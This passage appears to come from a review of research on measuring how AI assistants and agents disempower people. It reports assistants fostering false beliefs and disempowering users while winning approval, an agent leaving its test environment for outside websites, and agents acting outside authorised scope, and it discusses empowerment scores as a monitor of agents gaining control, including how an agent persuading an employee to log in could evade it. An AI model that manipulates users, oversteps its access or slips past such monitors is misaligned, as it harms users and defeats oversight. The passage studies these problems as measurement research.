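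The check is also too small to establish how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation as severe. The rate of 0.076 percent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 percent of the 110,233 conversations it received, that alone would produce about 1,100 severe ratings. But the first filter makes the rates too low, since in a separate test it removed about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not provide precise estimates, so "fewer than one in a thousand" is best treated as a rough indication.

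Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes both the assistant and the models that rated it, and benefits commercially from a low figure. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had no obvious reason to play down the problem. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations, but the researchers published their rating instructions, which another company could use to study its own assistant.

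### Rising rates and satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics doesn't fully explain the increase.

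But the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, and 30 of these have disempowerment potential. If a better model eliminates 400 complaints about broken code, the same 30 conversations make up 5 percent of the total instead of 3. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

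Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were also higher when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but lower when they had acted against their values. This makes sense, because people can't complain about a false belief until they notice that it is false. The ratings also fit the argument by Mitelut and colleagues that a system can earn approval by changing people.

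It is less clear whether training on approval makes assistants more disempowering. For this training, developers often use a *preference model*, which predicts which responses people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used a preference model to choose the best. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as the rest, so this preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowerment noticeably.

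We can't tell from these figures whether anyone lost an option. A user who asks Claude whether their partner is a narcissist might otherwise have asked a friend and got the same answer, and the transcript doesn't record what would have happened without Claude. The study also didn't measure effects on other people, such as the partner, which Sharma and colleagues leave to future research. If the user ends the relationship by sending a message Claude wrote, the partner may lose more than the user does.

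### Testing how assistants treat people's agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) compared 25 language models more directly in *HumanAgencyBench* by giving them all the same questions. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their actions, and test six behaviours that they think support it.

| What the assistant should do | Average score |
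|---|---|
| Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Respect the user's unusual values instead of steering them towards conventional ones | 42.1% |
| Correct a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student think instead of giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Decline to become the user's romantic partner, financial adviser or similar | 33.0% |

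OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour after filtering for quality and variety. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the responses. Each response starts with 10 points and loses points for specific faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result but asks not to be told the explanation directly. One model explained it anyway and scored 0, because its deductions totalled 18 points: 7 for giving the answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no direction for further learning.

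Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for respecting unusual values, at 25.1 percent. They scored 59.5 percent for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 percent for xAI's models. Some tests give higher scores for doing what the user asks and others for refusing, so an overall average hides a lot of variation. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a ranking or a training target.

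Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Twelve older models scored below 10 percent for asking clarifying questions, while several of the newest scored between 62 and 81 percent. But Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent for declining to form close relationships, and Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24 percent.

It is debatable whether all six behaviours support agency. An experienced user may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two job offers still has both options, as long as they can ignore the advice.

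The reliability of the grading is easier to test. Sturgeon and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they had three other models regrade the responses of 20 assistants, agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, and all the graders ranked the assistants in nearly the same order. The researchers also asked 468 people to rate 900 responses. Agreement between o3 and the average human rating was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between one person and the average of the others.

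o3 is closer to the average opinion than a typical rater is, but the low figure for people shows how much they disagree about what supports agency. The model graders may agree partly because they all follow the same list of faults, in which case they would share any mistakes in it.

*HumanAgencyBench* grades only a single response to each question, so it can't detect problems that build up over a conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests ten newer models in six-turn conversations with simulated teenage or adult users. Its 809 metrics cover well-being in general, including people's sense of agency. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 percent of the evaluations that looked for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 percent of the rest. The model that judged the conversations gave the same pass-or-fail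 verdict as most experts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed, where random guessing would match about half the time.

A real user could become less capable over the following year even if the assistant scores high on either benchmark. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether people become more or less able to act without the assistant after using it repeatedly, and notes that this requires a baseline. Researchers could test the programmer who lets an AI system write her code without the system before she starts using it and again two years later, and compare her with similar programmers who did not use it.

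### Measuring an AI agent's own influence

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate each AI system's effective empowerment instead of the person's. They study language models that act on their own, for example by using a web browser. Like Myers and colleagues, they compare how well a neural network can predict later states with and without knowing the action.

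In text, many sentences can describe the same state. "The agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts different sentences would treat them as two states. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. In a grid world with reworded descriptions, its typical error was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for simple counting. Results from a second test, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, are less consistent. The main results give a typical error of 0.13 bits, but the appendix reports an average estimate of 0.025 bits when the correct average was 0.295.

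Song and colleagues propose that agents with more empowerment should perform better on a wide range of tasks. They tested this in WebArena, a set of copies of real websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four sites, the ranking of agents by empowerment was close to their ranking by reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents could reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices. The correlation for all the sites together was 0.39, and they tested only four models.

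In a customer-service test, larger models had more empowerment and performed better on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where all the models did very badly, smaller models had more empowerment. The smaller models kept inventing commands that didn't exist, and each invalid command produced a different error message. Their actions therefore influenced what happened next but did not help them complete the tasks.

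### Empowerment as a warning sign

Operators could treat a sudden rise in an agent's empowerment as a sign that it is gaining control. Song and colleagues tested this on a shop's administration website, where an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed correct login details and −0.09 bits when it typed incorrect ones. (Mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error.) Nobody had told the program that passwords mattered, and the agent received no reward for logging in. Most of the evidence came from passwords, since the difference for usernames was not statistically significant.

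However, the agent needed to log in to do its task. A break-in that reached the same pages could get the same score, so someone would still have to specify what the agent was allowed to do.

In the copy of Reddit, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B left for outside websites in 43 of 106 attempts. It did poorly on its tasks, but the variety of sites it visited raised its empowerment score. Song and colleagues consider the score misleading here, which is true if the aim is to measure ability. The score still worked well as a warning sign, because operators would want to know that an agent had left its test environment, even if it had only confused the copy with the real site. But the invalid retail commands also raised the score, so a high value could mean either an escape or a string of error messages.

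False alarms would be a problem even with a fairly accurate score. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which give it new access. An alarm that detects nine of those ten and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other actions would produce about 200 false alarms. The program learns from recorded attempts what usually follows each action, so it might miss a way of gaining access that is absent from them. Song and colleagues say their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. It could therefore miss an agent that persuades an employee to log in on its behalf.

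Even a correct alarm would not show that anyone else had lost anything. An agent with access to the administration page might leave every employee's account alone or lock them all out. Reports from 2026 on agents that acted outside their authorised scope describe what the agents accessed and did, but measuring the loss to other people would also require knowing what those people could no longer do, and for how long.

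### What adoption figures leave out

The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns whole institutions, for which the easiest figures to collect are how many people use AI and for what. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) goes further by rating about 250,000 conversations on how much of the work the person directs. In 72 percent, the person led and the AI system assisted. In 18.2 percent, the AI system worked with little or no human input, most often on tasks such as making slides or converting documents. These percentages don't measure loss of freedom, because a person may lose nothing important by delegating their slides, and may direct every conversation with a chatbot yet have no influence over the automated system that decides on their loan.

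*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, and checking whether people can still predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending the people who oversee AI decisions some cases they ought to reject, to test whether they simply approve whatever they are sent. Suppose two benefits offices both use AI to draft 90 percent of their decisions. An auditor secretly adds 100 drafts with serious errors to each office's work. Staff in the first office catch 92 of them, and staff in the second catch 11. Both offices have the same adoption figure, but only the first still has much control over its decisions.

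The auditor needs to add errors to the drafts deliberately, because if staff normally reject few drafts, it could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them.

For governments, the argument by Kulveit and colleagues suggests different indicators, such as the share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages. But a government can have other large sources of revenue and stay democratic, as Norway has with its oil income, so one would also have to check whether the government had become less responsive to its citizens.

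A commenter on the post about measuring disempowerment points out that oversight can fail even when people notice the errors. Staff may hesitate to act because they fear legal liability, or the institution may respond too slowly. The auditor in the benefits offices should therefore record how many errors the staff notice, how many wrong decisions the office corrects, and how long the corrections take.
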